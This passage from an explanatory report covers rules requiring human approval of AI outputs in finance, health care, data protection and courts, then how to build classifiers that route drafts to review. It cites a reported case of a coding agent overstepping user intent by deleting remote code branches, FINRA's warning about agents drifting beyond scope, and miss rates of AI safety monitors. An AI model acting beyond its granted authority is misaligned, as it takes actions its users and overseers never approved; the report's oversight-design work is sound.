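In a comment letter to FINRA, Gupta (2026), a data scientist who works on financial models, makes the most ambitious argument for the proposal. Gupta writes that when a model drafts ten thousand messages, reviewing any one of them is "theater", and that firms should supervise the model instead. They would test it against the standards in Rule 2210 before using it, monitor its live output and have people independent of the sales desk assess it. A person would still review performance claims and messages about complex products. The argument is persuasive for errors that a model repeats, because a good test will find them sooner than a human reviewer will. But Gupta goes too far in writing that the risk is "never a single message", because a customer who moves a pension on the basis of one false message can lose money even if the other 9,999 are accurate.

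The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT, 2026) objects that the present duty requires as much attention for a scheduled market commentary as for a solicitation for a complex product. The example is weak, since commentary that promotes nothing is already exempt. ICFDT's argument about the qualifications factor is better. If a machine writes the message, a firm can assess only the qualifications of the person who checked it, so ICFDT wants firms to record that person's identity. ICFDT issues professional credentials and acknowledges that it would benefit if FINRA gave them more weight. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, also supports the proposal, as a way to assign reviewers where they do the most good.

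Even supporters have doubts about how firms would apply it. Collins asks whether a firm must review every podcast, video or AI-generated item to grade its risk, or may rely on a documented sample. Reviewing everything would save little time, while sampling would mean grading some items that nobody has seen. Arroyave, who used to build compliance systems at a brokerage firm, complains that FINRA has not defined "reasonably designed" procedures, so firms may learn what the term means only when FINRA penalises them. Arroyave also wants an audit trail of which model version assessed each message, and wants ambiguous or slang-heavy language to go to a person by default. Arroyave claims in the letter, without citing a test, that AI cannot reliably interpret phrases such as "we killed that trade". This probably underrates current models, but the default is sensible for any message whose meaning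 remains in doubt.

The strongest objection is that a firm has little incentive to consider its customers' losses when it decides what a principal must read. FINRA acknowledges that oversight of some communications may fall, but it expects no material loss of protection because firms would still have to meet the same content standards. This protection would depend on FINRA finding violations afterwards. Ending a general approval duty also seems broader than the "narrow and targeted" rule changes that NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, had urged a year earlier, when it also asked FINRA to put investor protection first.

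Comments on the notice closed on 11 September 2026. FINRA would next have to file a rule change with the SEC, and principals must keep approving retail communications unless an approved change takes effect. Two related proposals would also loosen FINRA's rules. One, filed on the same day as the notice, would end the requirement that a principal approve late allocations of investment advisers' bulk orders. The other would relax Rule 2210's limits on projections of future returns. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, opposes it, arguing that such projections are misleading in most circumstances. If the SEC approved both the projections proposal and the change proposed in the July notice, a firm whose own procedures allowed it might be able to publish an AI-written projection that no principal had read.

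FINRA is more cautious about AI that takes actions than about AI that only writes. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents that complete tasks with "minimal or no human validation" may drift beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors. It suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests giving agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changes to accounts, which would be a structural control.

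These are suggestions and create no duty of approval. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an earlier article on agents, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, listed acting without human approval as a risk but stated that the article imposed no new requirements. Ruppert also noted that firms were beginning to explore agents that execute trades. Elsewhere in the 2027 report, according to Almazora, FINRA highlights having a principal approve every customer's subscription to a private credit product in advance. So FINRA still sees value in case-by-case approval where a single transaction can tie up a customer's savings.

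### Refusals of medical care

State legislatures have been adding approval duties for health insurers, while FINRA proposes to remove one for brokers. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, governs *utilization review*, in which an insurer decides whether the treatment a doctor has requested is medically necessary. The insurer may use AI, but the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

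The professional must decide before the insurer issues a refusal. When the insurer notifies the doctor, it must give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The name identifies who is answerable but is only limited evidence of their review, because it doesn't show what they read. Still, it gives the doctor someone to call and the professional a reason to know the file.

California's ban covers refusals, delays and changes, so an insurer can apparently still let software approve a scan in seconds. The statute also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, but that clause refers back to a provision on who may refuse or change a request, so it may not cover approvals. It makes sense to treat approvals and refusals differently, because a wrong approval costs the insurer some money, whereas a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment.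 Because the ban extends to delay, the insurer also needs enough reviewers. If the law banned only automatic refusals, an insurer could comply by holding every doubtful request for weeks, and patients would still go untreated.

Later state laws have the same aim but draw the line in different places:

- Nebraska, since January 2026, has prohibited insurers' reviewers from using an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" for refusing, delaying or changing care on medical grounds.
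- Texas, since September 2025, has prohibited them from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", with exceptions for administrative support and fraud detection.
- Arizona, since July 2026, has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to exercise independent judgement.

Suppose an AI tool recommends refusing coverage for a back operation, and a physician reads the recommendation and agrees within a minute. That may satisfy Nebraska's law, since the AI was not the only basis for the decision. In Arizona, compliance depends on whether the physician exercised any independent judgement. In Texas, a patient could argue that the tool partly made the determination. An insurer operating in all three states would be safest if the physician reached a view from the medical file before seeing the AI's recommendation.

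None of these laws covers every insured patient. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules. Two patients in the same city with the same insurer's logo on their cards may therefore have different rights to a human decision.

### Messages to patients and AI in therapy

California took a milder approach. Assembly Bill 3030, also in force since 1 January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a health facility, clinic or doctor's practice produces with generative AI. Each message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The notice goes at the beginning of a letter or email, stays on the screen throughout an online chat, and plays at the start and end of an audio message. The law does not cover messages about appointments,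 billing or other clerical matters.

The notice is not required if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic can therefore have a nurse check each AI-written explanation of a blood test and send it without a notice, or release the explanations automatically with one. The law never requires approval, so a gate built to comply with it could release any message that has either been reviewed by a provider or carries the notice.

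If a nurse clicks "reviewed" after only a glance, the message can go out without the notice, and the patient gets neither a proper check nor the warning that comes with an unreviewed message. The law does not require a record of the review, so the clinic may later find it hard to prove that anyone read the message. It is safer for a clinic to keep the notice even on reviewed messages unless it can show who read them.

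Illinois is much stricter about therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, in practice puts AI outputs into three tiers. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and messages about the logistics of appointments. AI may draft treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations only if the therapist reviews and approves them. The therapist may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions, and no approval can make these uses lawful.

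The Act also bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Its exceptions include religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. The rule will be hard to apply to a general chatbot, because someone who asks for advice about sleep may go on to describe suicidal thoughts, even though the provider never offered therapy. It is clearer within a therapist's practice. Editing and sending an AI-drafted treatment plan counts as approving it. A therapist who connects a chatbot to clients overnight breaks the law even if every reply is good.

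### Decisions about individuals in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 would not require anyone to approve the hypothetical bank's refusal letter, because the credit team made the decision, but it would apply to the decision itself if a model had refused the request.

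An organisation may make such decisions automatically only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards can operate after the decision has taken effect, so a lender that meets the contract condition can refuse an application automatically and have an employee reconsider it later if the applicant complains. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a lender could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

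Outside the exceptions, a person must take part in each decision, and a token signature is not enough. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. Article 22 may therefore apply to the scoring even when a bank employee makes the final decision, if that employee nearly always follows the score.

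The regulation does not require a specific approval record for these decisions, but an organisation must be able to show that it complies. If it claims that people make its decisions, it would be wise to keep evidence of how often they decide against the model's recommendation.

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion, are still more tightly restricted. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make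 regulations on what that means.

For an ordinary credit refusal, British law mainly gives the applicant a right to have a person review the decision afterwards. This requires far fewer reviews than prior approval, since only some applicants will object. But it protects applicants less well when the harm is immediate, as when a family loses a flat because a model rejected their rental application on the day the landlord chose a tenant.

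### Two people for a face match

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties concern oversight of the system as a whole, so a bank could meet them without having an employee approve every credit score, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still require a person to take part in the decision.

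Article 14 requires case-by-case approval only for *remote biometric identification*, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, two members of staff would each have to check the match before a guard turned the visitor away. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

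The Act requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the result, and the organisation must generally keep these logs for at least six months. The two checkers may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. Two people who see the same blurred image and the same high match score can easily make the same mistake, so the second check is much less useful if the second checker can already see the first one's answer.

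Under a large exemption, EU or national law may waive the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the check would be disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so people may lack the protection where they most need it.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment and remote biometric identification. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, so a European bank cannot use the delay to justify removing people from its credit decisions.

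### Court filings: the signature as approval

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates AI drafting, requires at least one named lawyer to sign every pleading, written motion and similar paper in American federal courts. A party without a lawyer must sign its own papers. By presenting a paper to the court, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The rule applies equally whether a junior colleague or a model drafted the paper. It has no low-risk tier, so even a two-page request for more time needs a signature.

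A lawyer's signature on a court filing is both the approval and the proof of it, but it does not block a filing whose content is wrong. In electronic filing, a lawyer's name in the signature block counts as a signature if the lawyer authorised the filing and it was submitted through the lawyer's own account. The court's software can check the login but not whether the lawyer read the cases. An AI agent with the lawyer's password could file a brief full of invented precedents, and the court would find out only when a judge or the other side looked them up.

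*Johnson v. Dunn*, which a federal court in Alabama decided in July 2025, shows how such a signature can fail inside a large firm. Lawyers from Butler Snow were defending a former head of the state's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of them, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking that the cases existed, and they did not. The firm had a policy restricting AI use, and experienced lawyers had put their names to the motions, but nobody looked up the added cases before filing.

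Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred the matter to the state's bar authorities. She also ordered them to give the decision to their clients and to the judges in their other cases. She considered a fine too weak because many lawyers had made the same mistake after courts had fined others for it. Two of the three had not used ChatGPT, but were at fault for putting their names to work they had not verified.

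The penalty gives lawyers a strong reason to check, but it comes after release. To prevent the error, a law firm can keep the filing password away from its drafting software and have a separate program look up every citation before a lawyer signs. A program can confirm that a case exists more reliably than a tired associate can, but the lawyer still has to judge whether the case supports the argument.

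### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Outputs | Who must act | Approval of each output before release? | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2210, retail communications: in force, with replacement proposed in July 2026 | Promotional messages to more than 25 retail investors in 30 days | Registered principal | Yes | Copy, dates of use, approver's name and date of approval |
| FINRA Rule 2210, correspondence: in force | Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors | The firm, through its supervisors | No, oversight of the system | Written procedures and training records |
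| California SB 1120: in force since January 2025 | Insurers' refusals, delays and changes of care on medical grounds | Physician or other competent licensed professional | Yes | Name and telephone number given to the doctor |
| California AB 3030: in force since January 2025 | AI-written clinical messages to patients | Licensed or certified provider, if the clinic omits the AI notice | No, review or disclosure | No set record of review |
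| Illinois therapy law: in force since August 2025 | AI-drafted treatment plans and recommendations | Licensed therapist | Yes; AI may not conduct therapy at all | No set record of approval |
| GDPR Article 22: in force since May 2018 | Automated decisions with legal or similar effects | Person able to change the decision | Yes, unless an exception applies | General duty to demonstrate compliance |
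| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D: in force since February 2026 | The same kind of decisions | Person who reconsiders the decision on request | Usually no; tighter limits for sensitive data | General duty to demonstrate compliance |
| EU AI Act Article 14, general duty: from December 2027 for Annex III uses | Outputs of high-risk systems | Trained overseers | No, oversight of the system | System logs |
| EU AI Act Article 14, biometric check: from December 2027 | Actions based on a remote biometric match | Two competent people | Yes, with exemptions for police and border use | Logs that identify both people |
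| US Federal Rule 11: in force | Pleadings, motions and similar court papers | Lawyer, or a party without one | Yes | Signature |

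## Assigning a tier to each output as it is produced

A rule that a person must approve every credit refusal protects customers only if the bank's software detects the refusals the model writes. The program that does this, by giving each draft a tier, is called a *classifier*.

### From draft to tier

Suppose a customer who has missed two loan payments asks in the bank's app, "So I don't have to pay anything until March?" The model drafts the reply "Yes, that's right." A classifier can use six pieces of information about this draft to assign its tier.

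| What the classifier reads | In this case | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Send a chat message | No money moves, so probably low risk |
| Template | None | Nobody has graded this wording in advance |
| Recipient | One customer, two payments behind | An error could hurt this customer more than most |
| Amount | None in the reply | Below every limit |
| Text | "Yes, that's right" | Routine |
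| Conversation so far | The customer asked about not paying until March | The reply grants a payment holiday |

Only the conversation shows that the reply belongs in the top tier, so a classifier that read the draft alone would miss it.

The classifier may also need the account's recent history. A message confirming a new address is harmless on its own, and so is one saying that a replacement card is in the post, but together they may mean that the card is going to a thief. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) warn of actions that are safe individually but dangerous in combination.

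The bank should take the recipient, the amount and the type of action from the command that will send the message, and look up missed payments in its own records. If the bank relies instead on the model's description of its draft, a model that misinterprets the conversation will probably mislabel the reply too.

The classifier returns a tier and, ideally, a reason such as "grants a payment holiday", so the reviewer knows where to look. The tier determines whether the draft is released automatically or goes to the review queue.

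Some drafts should be neither released nor reviewed. If a draft contains another customer's account number, a reviewer has nothing to approve, so the software can discard it and request a new one. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse". The paper argues that a guard with only two labels, safe and unsafe, sends every uncertain case to users, which encourages approval fatigue.

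The order of the checks also matters. Huang and Zhou first run the rules that block an action, then the rules that allow one, and send whatever is left to a person. If the bank ran its release rules first, it could send a message about opening hours that also quoted a stranger's card number before any blocking rule had run.

### Rules, trained classifiers and language-model judges

A fixed rule is a line of code, such as "if the template is a credit refusal, or the amount is above $500, use the top tier". It takes almost no compute to run and gives the same answer every time, and a compliance officer can read it. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) uses the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Simple code can check whether the firm met the deadline by comparing two dates, and using a language model for this would be wasteful. Deciding whether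 a conflict is material takes judgement, which simple code can't provide. Fixed rules also miss whatever their authors did not anticipate. For example, a rule that searches for "payment holiday" or "hardship" would miss the reply "Yes, that's right", even if it confirmed a payment holiday.

A classifier learns from examples that people have already sorted. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, compared this method with fixed rules at a hospital in southern Thailand. Nearly a third of the hospital's 63,201 blood counts needed human review, for example because platelets had clumped in the sample. On 12,641 results set aside for testing, the hospital's rules flagged 89% of those that needed review but passed fewer than half of the others. The best trained model flagged 95% and passed 81% of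 the others. At a more cautious setting, it flagged 97.5% and passed 69%.

The trained model was therefore better on both counts. But it was trained on one year of one hospital's results, and the study did not test whether its accuracy would last. Trained classifiers are least accurate on rare or new cases. If the bank launches a new kind of loan in June, the training data for a classifier trained in May will include no letters refusing that loan.

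A language-model judge is a second model that reads the draft and the conversation and answers a question such as "Does this reply change what the customer owes?" It can handle wording that nobody anticipated. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on a system that vets the actions of AI agents, tested fixed rules and language-model judges mainly on attacks that a program can recognise only by their intent. The rules classified about half of the cases correctly, while four judges each got more than four-fifths right.

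Judges raise false alarms when they lack local knowledge. An earlier paper on a system of the same name, *AgentTrust* (2026), used a judge to review every action that the rules had not blocked. The judge objected to harmless actions because it lacked information about the project's policies and the environment. A pilot used the judge only when the rules returned an uncertain or mildly concerning result. Compared with reviewing every unblocked action, this kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added about 30% as many false alarms.

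The bank could not safely copy that shortcut, because its rules would misclassify "Yes, that's right" with high confidence. It would do better to have a judge read every free-form message from the model, and to rely on rules alone only for fixed templates. Each judgement in that study took about 1.6 seconds, so even 10,000 messages would need less than five hours of computing, which the bank could spread over several machines.

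The scores that models attach to their answers are hard to use for small adjustments to the number of cases sent for human review. *READY or Not* (2026) measured what share of cases different models would send to a person as the reliability target became stricter. For Claude Opus 5, the share rose from 0.8% to 22.4% and then to 37.9%, because its confidence scores took only a few distinct values. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent every case to a person at the two stricter targets. A bank that wants a slightly more cautious classifier may therefore end up with a much longer review queue.

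### Safe defaults

Every classifier will receive some drafts that it can't grade. *Not Self-Decidable* argues that a check nobody assigns still ends up somewhere by default, so the bank should choose its defaults deliberately. If the classifier crashes or does not recognise a type of message, the message should go to the top tier. This will irritate staff when a new product puts a hundred unknown messages in the queue on its first morning, but their complaints will get someone to write a rule. If unknown messages went out automatically, nobody would have a reason to look at them.

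A mixed message should take the highest tier of anything in it. If a reply gives the branch's opening hours, explains a fee and turns down a request for easier payment terms, the refusal determines the tier. Under this rule, longer messages are more likely to need review. If a letter makes 20 statements and each independently has a 95% chance of passing the rules, the whole letter has a 36% chance. The bank could send the harmless part separately, though some customers would find a partial answer more confusing than a late one.

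Any model that grades outputs should follow the earlier rule that a message's content may raise its tier but never lower it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows what happens without this rule. In its auto mode, a classifier replaces most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that several subscription plans would use this mode by default. The classifier has two stages, and the second can clear an action that the first has flagged. According to figures from March relayed by the blog gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, while the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%.

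The second stage also cleared actions it should have stopped. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In one example Anthropic gives, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. The first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 cases, and the full pipeline missed 17%. That may be a fair trade for a programmer who would otherwise face constant interruptions, but it would be a poor one for credit refusals. The sample is small, and the models have since improved. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test on deliberately ambiguous cases that found a far higher miss rate, partly because many risky changes were file edits, which bypassed the classifier.

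Any edit should send the draft back through the classifier. An employee who adds "and we'll refund it" to an explanation of a fee, for example, turns the explanation into a promise to pay. A new message from the customer should also send a waiting draft back, because "Yes, that's right" may now answer a different question.

### What under-tiering costs

Suppose the classifier labels 1% of the bank's 500 daily high-consequence messages as routine. Five messages a day, or 1,825 a year, then go out without review. If 3% of them contain a harmful error, that is about 55 errors a year, which cost about $1.4 million at the $25,000 per error assumed earlier. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would have stopped about 33 of them.

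Reviewers would miss far more errors than these 55 in the messages they do see. About 15 of the other 495 messages a day contain errors, and reviewers would let about six of those through, or roughly 2,200 a year. On these figures, the bank would gain more from better reviewing than from a better classifier.

But the calculation assumes that misfiled messages are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, which is doubtful. A classifier is most likely to miss unusual messages, such as one about a payment holiday that no employee agreed to. If half of the misfiled messages were wrong, more than 900 errors a year would go out without review.

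Making the classifier more cautious lengthens the queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, defines the two rates the bank has to balance. The *missed-danger rate* is the share of dangerous actions the guard lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe actions it sends to a person. False alarms matter more at the bank than in a laboratory because only one message in 20 belongs in the bank's top tier. If the bank's classifier performed as well as the Thai hospital's best model, it would misfile about 25 of the 500 high-consequence messages a day. It would also hold about 1,760 of the other 9,500 for review, so only one in five messages in the reviewers' queue would belong there.

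### How many test cases are enough?

To find out whether its miss rate is really as low as 1%, the bank can run the classifier on messages whose correct tier it already knows. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on *n* high-consequence messages. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution:

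*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For more than about 30 cases, this is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. If there are no misses in 300 cases, the miss rate is below about 1%, and if there are none in 3,000, it is below about 0.1%. With one miss, it takes about 4,700 cases to reach the 0.1% bound. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

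Only high-consequence messages count towards *n*. A random sample of 3,000 of the bank's messages would include about 150 of them, so even if the classifier caught them all, the test would show only that its miss rate is below 2%. To find 3,000 high-consequence messages in ordinary traffic, people would have to grade about 60,000 messages. The bank can't test the classifier on its own top-tier queue instead, because that queue leaves out the high-consequence messages it missed. Old refusals and complaint replies from the bank's files would be easier to collect, but they would not include the unusual cases that worry the bank most.

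The result also depends on how thoroughly the test messages are checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the people grading the test messages, like the classifier, see "Yes, that's right" without the question before it, they will agree with the classifier and record no miss.

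### How hospital laboratories release results

Hospital laboratories have sorted outputs this way for much longer than users of language models, and have published more about how well it works. Traditionally, a specialist checks an analyser's result, such as the potassium level in a blood sample, before it enters the patient's record. With *autoverification*, software applies the laboratory's rules to each result, releases those that pass and holds the others for a specialist. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back more than 50 years.

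Most laboratories combine several kinds of rule:

- *Instrument warnings* hold a result when the analyser reports a problem, such as a clot in the sample.
- *Range limits* set the lowest and highest values that the software may release.
- *Delta checks* compare a result with the patient's earlier ones. A sudden change may mean that the patient is getting worse, or that someone has mixed up two samples.
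- *Critical values* suggest immediate danger. A specialist confirms them and quickly alerts the doctor.
- *Consistency checks* compare related tests. The albumin in a sample can't exceed the total protein, for example, because albumin is a protein.

Laboratories involve a person when a result is a critical value because of what is at stake, even if the value is accurate. The other rules mostly check for signs that the number is wrong. Laboratories therefore sort results by both consequence and doubt about accuracy, and a result has to pass both kinds of test.

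Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) rules out automatic release when the patient's age or sex is missing, because the normal range may depend on them. Where results go out as soon as the analysis ends, staff must be able to stop the process at any time. The laboratory should retest the system whenever the rules or the analysis change, and at least once a year.

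*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes the software that a hospital in Shenyang, China, uses for blood-clotting tests. Laboratories regularly run control samples to check that their analysers are accurate. If a control fails, or if the software has received no control result for 24 hours, it holds every patient's results, however normal they look. The bank could similarly give its classifier 50 messages with known tiers each morning and stop automatic release if the classifier misfiled any of them. No control failed in the Shenyang system's first six months, so the study does not show how staff would cope with a sudden backlog of several hundred results a day.

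The same software uses the hospital's records to take context into account. A normal clotting time is reassuring for most patients, but in someone taking warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, it may mean the dose is too low. The software therefore applies different limits to patients on warfarin and holds results that it would release for anyone else.

At a university hospital in Turkey, the software had no access to patients' clinical information because of data-security concerns (Çinpolat, 2026, *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*). Specialists there so had to check results that were abnormal but expected, such as unusual hormone levels in patients with a known thyroid disorder.

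### How much the laboratories release

In *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried four sets of rules for automatic release on 47,887 results at a hospital in Beijing. HbA1c is a measure of average blood sugar over two or three months. All four sets used 28 instrument warnings and allowed automatic release only for results between 4.5% and 7.5%. They differed in how they compared a result with the patient's previous one and with a separate blood-sugar test. The share released automatically ranged from about 79% to 84%. The researchers estimated a saving of about two hours per result from the usual wait for a reviewer, but did not measure it in use.

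Çinpolat compared a month before automatic release with a month after. The median time from receiving a sample to releasing the result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. The share of results that missed the laboratory's time target fell only slightly, from 6.4% to 5.8%.

The software released 71% of individual results, but only 21% of tubes had every result released automatically. The laboratory may run a dozen tests on one tube and report them together, and a single abnormal value requires a specialist's review. The bank would likewise find that a smaller share of whole letters than of sentences passes its rules. Çinpolat's laboratory also sends any repeat of a held test to a specialist, even if the new result is normal, so that staff can't rerun a suspicious sample until it passes.

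### How many wrong results got through

Far fewer studies have measured wrong releases than speed. *Combined strategy of knowledge-based rule selection and historical data percentile-based range determination* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest figures. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai had applied 359 rules to 60 tests since 2012. Of these rules, 227 dealt with the analyser's measuring range and alarms, 60 were range limits, 60 were delta checks, eight covered critical values and four compared related tests. A report had to pass every rule that applied to it.

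Experts from 20 hospitals checked 20,996 reports by hand and decided that 1,808 of them should not have gone out automatically. The 359 rules held 1,605 of these and released the other 203. The rules also held 8,997 reports that the experts considered fine, so only 49.5% of all reports were released.

The hospital then designed a looser system, which had 428 rules but skipped the range limits for patients with an earlier result. It set the limits from past results, generally so that each rule would hold fewer than 10% of reports. Automatic release rose to 73.9%, and wrong releases rose from 203 to 442. Zhu and colleagues call the new system's effectiveness "comparable", which is generous because it wrongly released more than twice as many reports. For every 21 extra reports released, the system let through one more that the experts would have held. The 10% ceiling is a weak basis for a safety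 rule, because it limits how much work a rule creates regardless of how much harm the rule prevents.

The other laboratories produced weaker evidence, for different reasons:

| Study | How researchers looked for wrong releases | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, clotting tests | Two reviewers checked every report during a two-month trial | 5 missed out of 863 problem reports in the first month, 0 out of 892 in the second |
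| Gao and colleagues, HbA1c | They re-examined only the results that the rules held | No figure for wrong releases |
| Çinpolat, general chemistry and hormones | No full comparison with specialists' decisions | No figure for wrong releases |

Wang and colleagues' trial was the best designed of these, because the software released nothing until people had checked its decisions. All five misses involved small clots that the analyser had not detected, and the hospital added a consistency rule for such clots before the second month. With no misses in 892 problem reports, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.34% on the miss rate. That is good, but it doesn't justify the "100%" sensitivity in the abstract.

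*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial of thyroid-testing software at the same Beijing hospital as the HbA1c study. Senior staff checked 151 of the 4,540 results that the software passed and found nothing wrong. A sample this small can't rule out an error rate of nearly 2%, or about 90 wrong releases among the 4,540.

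KingMed, a Chinese laboratory company, tests its software against staff decisions before letting it release results automatically, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*. Staff first issue the reports themselves, while the software counts the reports that it would have released and that staff did not change. Automatic release begins only after the count reaches a set number, such as 3,000 or 5,000. If an employee corrects a report and traces the problem to a faulty or missing rule, the count returns to zero. Staff can't edit a rule, only delete it and enter a new one, which then has to pass its own test. Of 833 rules tested, 51 failed, mostly because of human error such as a misplaced capital letter.

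KingMed's clean run of 3,000 shows that fewer than about 0.1% of the reports cleared for release needed correction. It does not measure the share of high-consequence cases that are missed, as a test on 3,000 such cases would. For the bank, 0.1% of 7,000 routine messages would be seven a day. If all seven were misfiled high-consequence messages, the classifier would be missing 1.4% of the top tier. KingMed also reports more than 3.5 million automatic releases without a clinical complaint. This suggests that obvious mistakes are rare, but a doctor who receives a wrong but plausible number has no reason to complain.

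The experts these studies use to judge the software disagree with each other. Ünlü Gül and colleagues asked seven reviewers to judge 328 reports, 255 of which the software had passed. One reviewer would have held six of the 255, and another 45. Of the 73 reports that the software held, the reviewers would have released between 23 and 48. A miss rate depends partly on whose judgement counts as correct, so a bank should have at least two people grade its test messages independently before it trusts the score.

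### Why text is harder to sort than numbers

A potassium result has a unit, a normal range and usually an earlier value for comparison, so software can calculate that it is 10% higher than last week's. A letter has no such scale. "You need to pay by Friday" and "You don't need to pay by Friday" have nearly identical wording but opposite effects. The bank can also grant a payment holiday in many ways, including "Yes, that's right", so a list of phrases to flag will never be complete.

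Laboratories themselves do not extend automation to free text. In their thyroid study, Gao and colleagues treat releasing a number and writing an interpretation of it as separate tasks. They consider the second still hard to automate because the right comment depends on the patient's medication and other circumstances. Language models write such comments fluently, but this makes a wrong comment harder for software to distinguish from a right one.

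Laboratory rules also deal with a fairly stable source of error, since a clot disturbs a clotting test in much the same way from year to year. A bank may replace its language model several times a year, and each new version can phrase things differently and make different mistakes, so the bank has to repeat its tests much more often than the Croatian guidance recommends for laboratories.

The bank can, however, have the model choose an approved template and fill in separate fields for the decision, the amount and the date. Fixed rules can then check each field against the customer's record, as a laboratory checks albumin against total protein, and the template sets the minimum tier. A language-model judge would still read any sentence the model added, and could send the letter to a higher tier. This would make the bank's replies stiffer, and some customers would get a form letter when a few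 plain words would have been kinder. That seems acceptable for the 500 messages in the top tier, and many banks already write such letters from templates.

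## Separating the power to draft from the power to send

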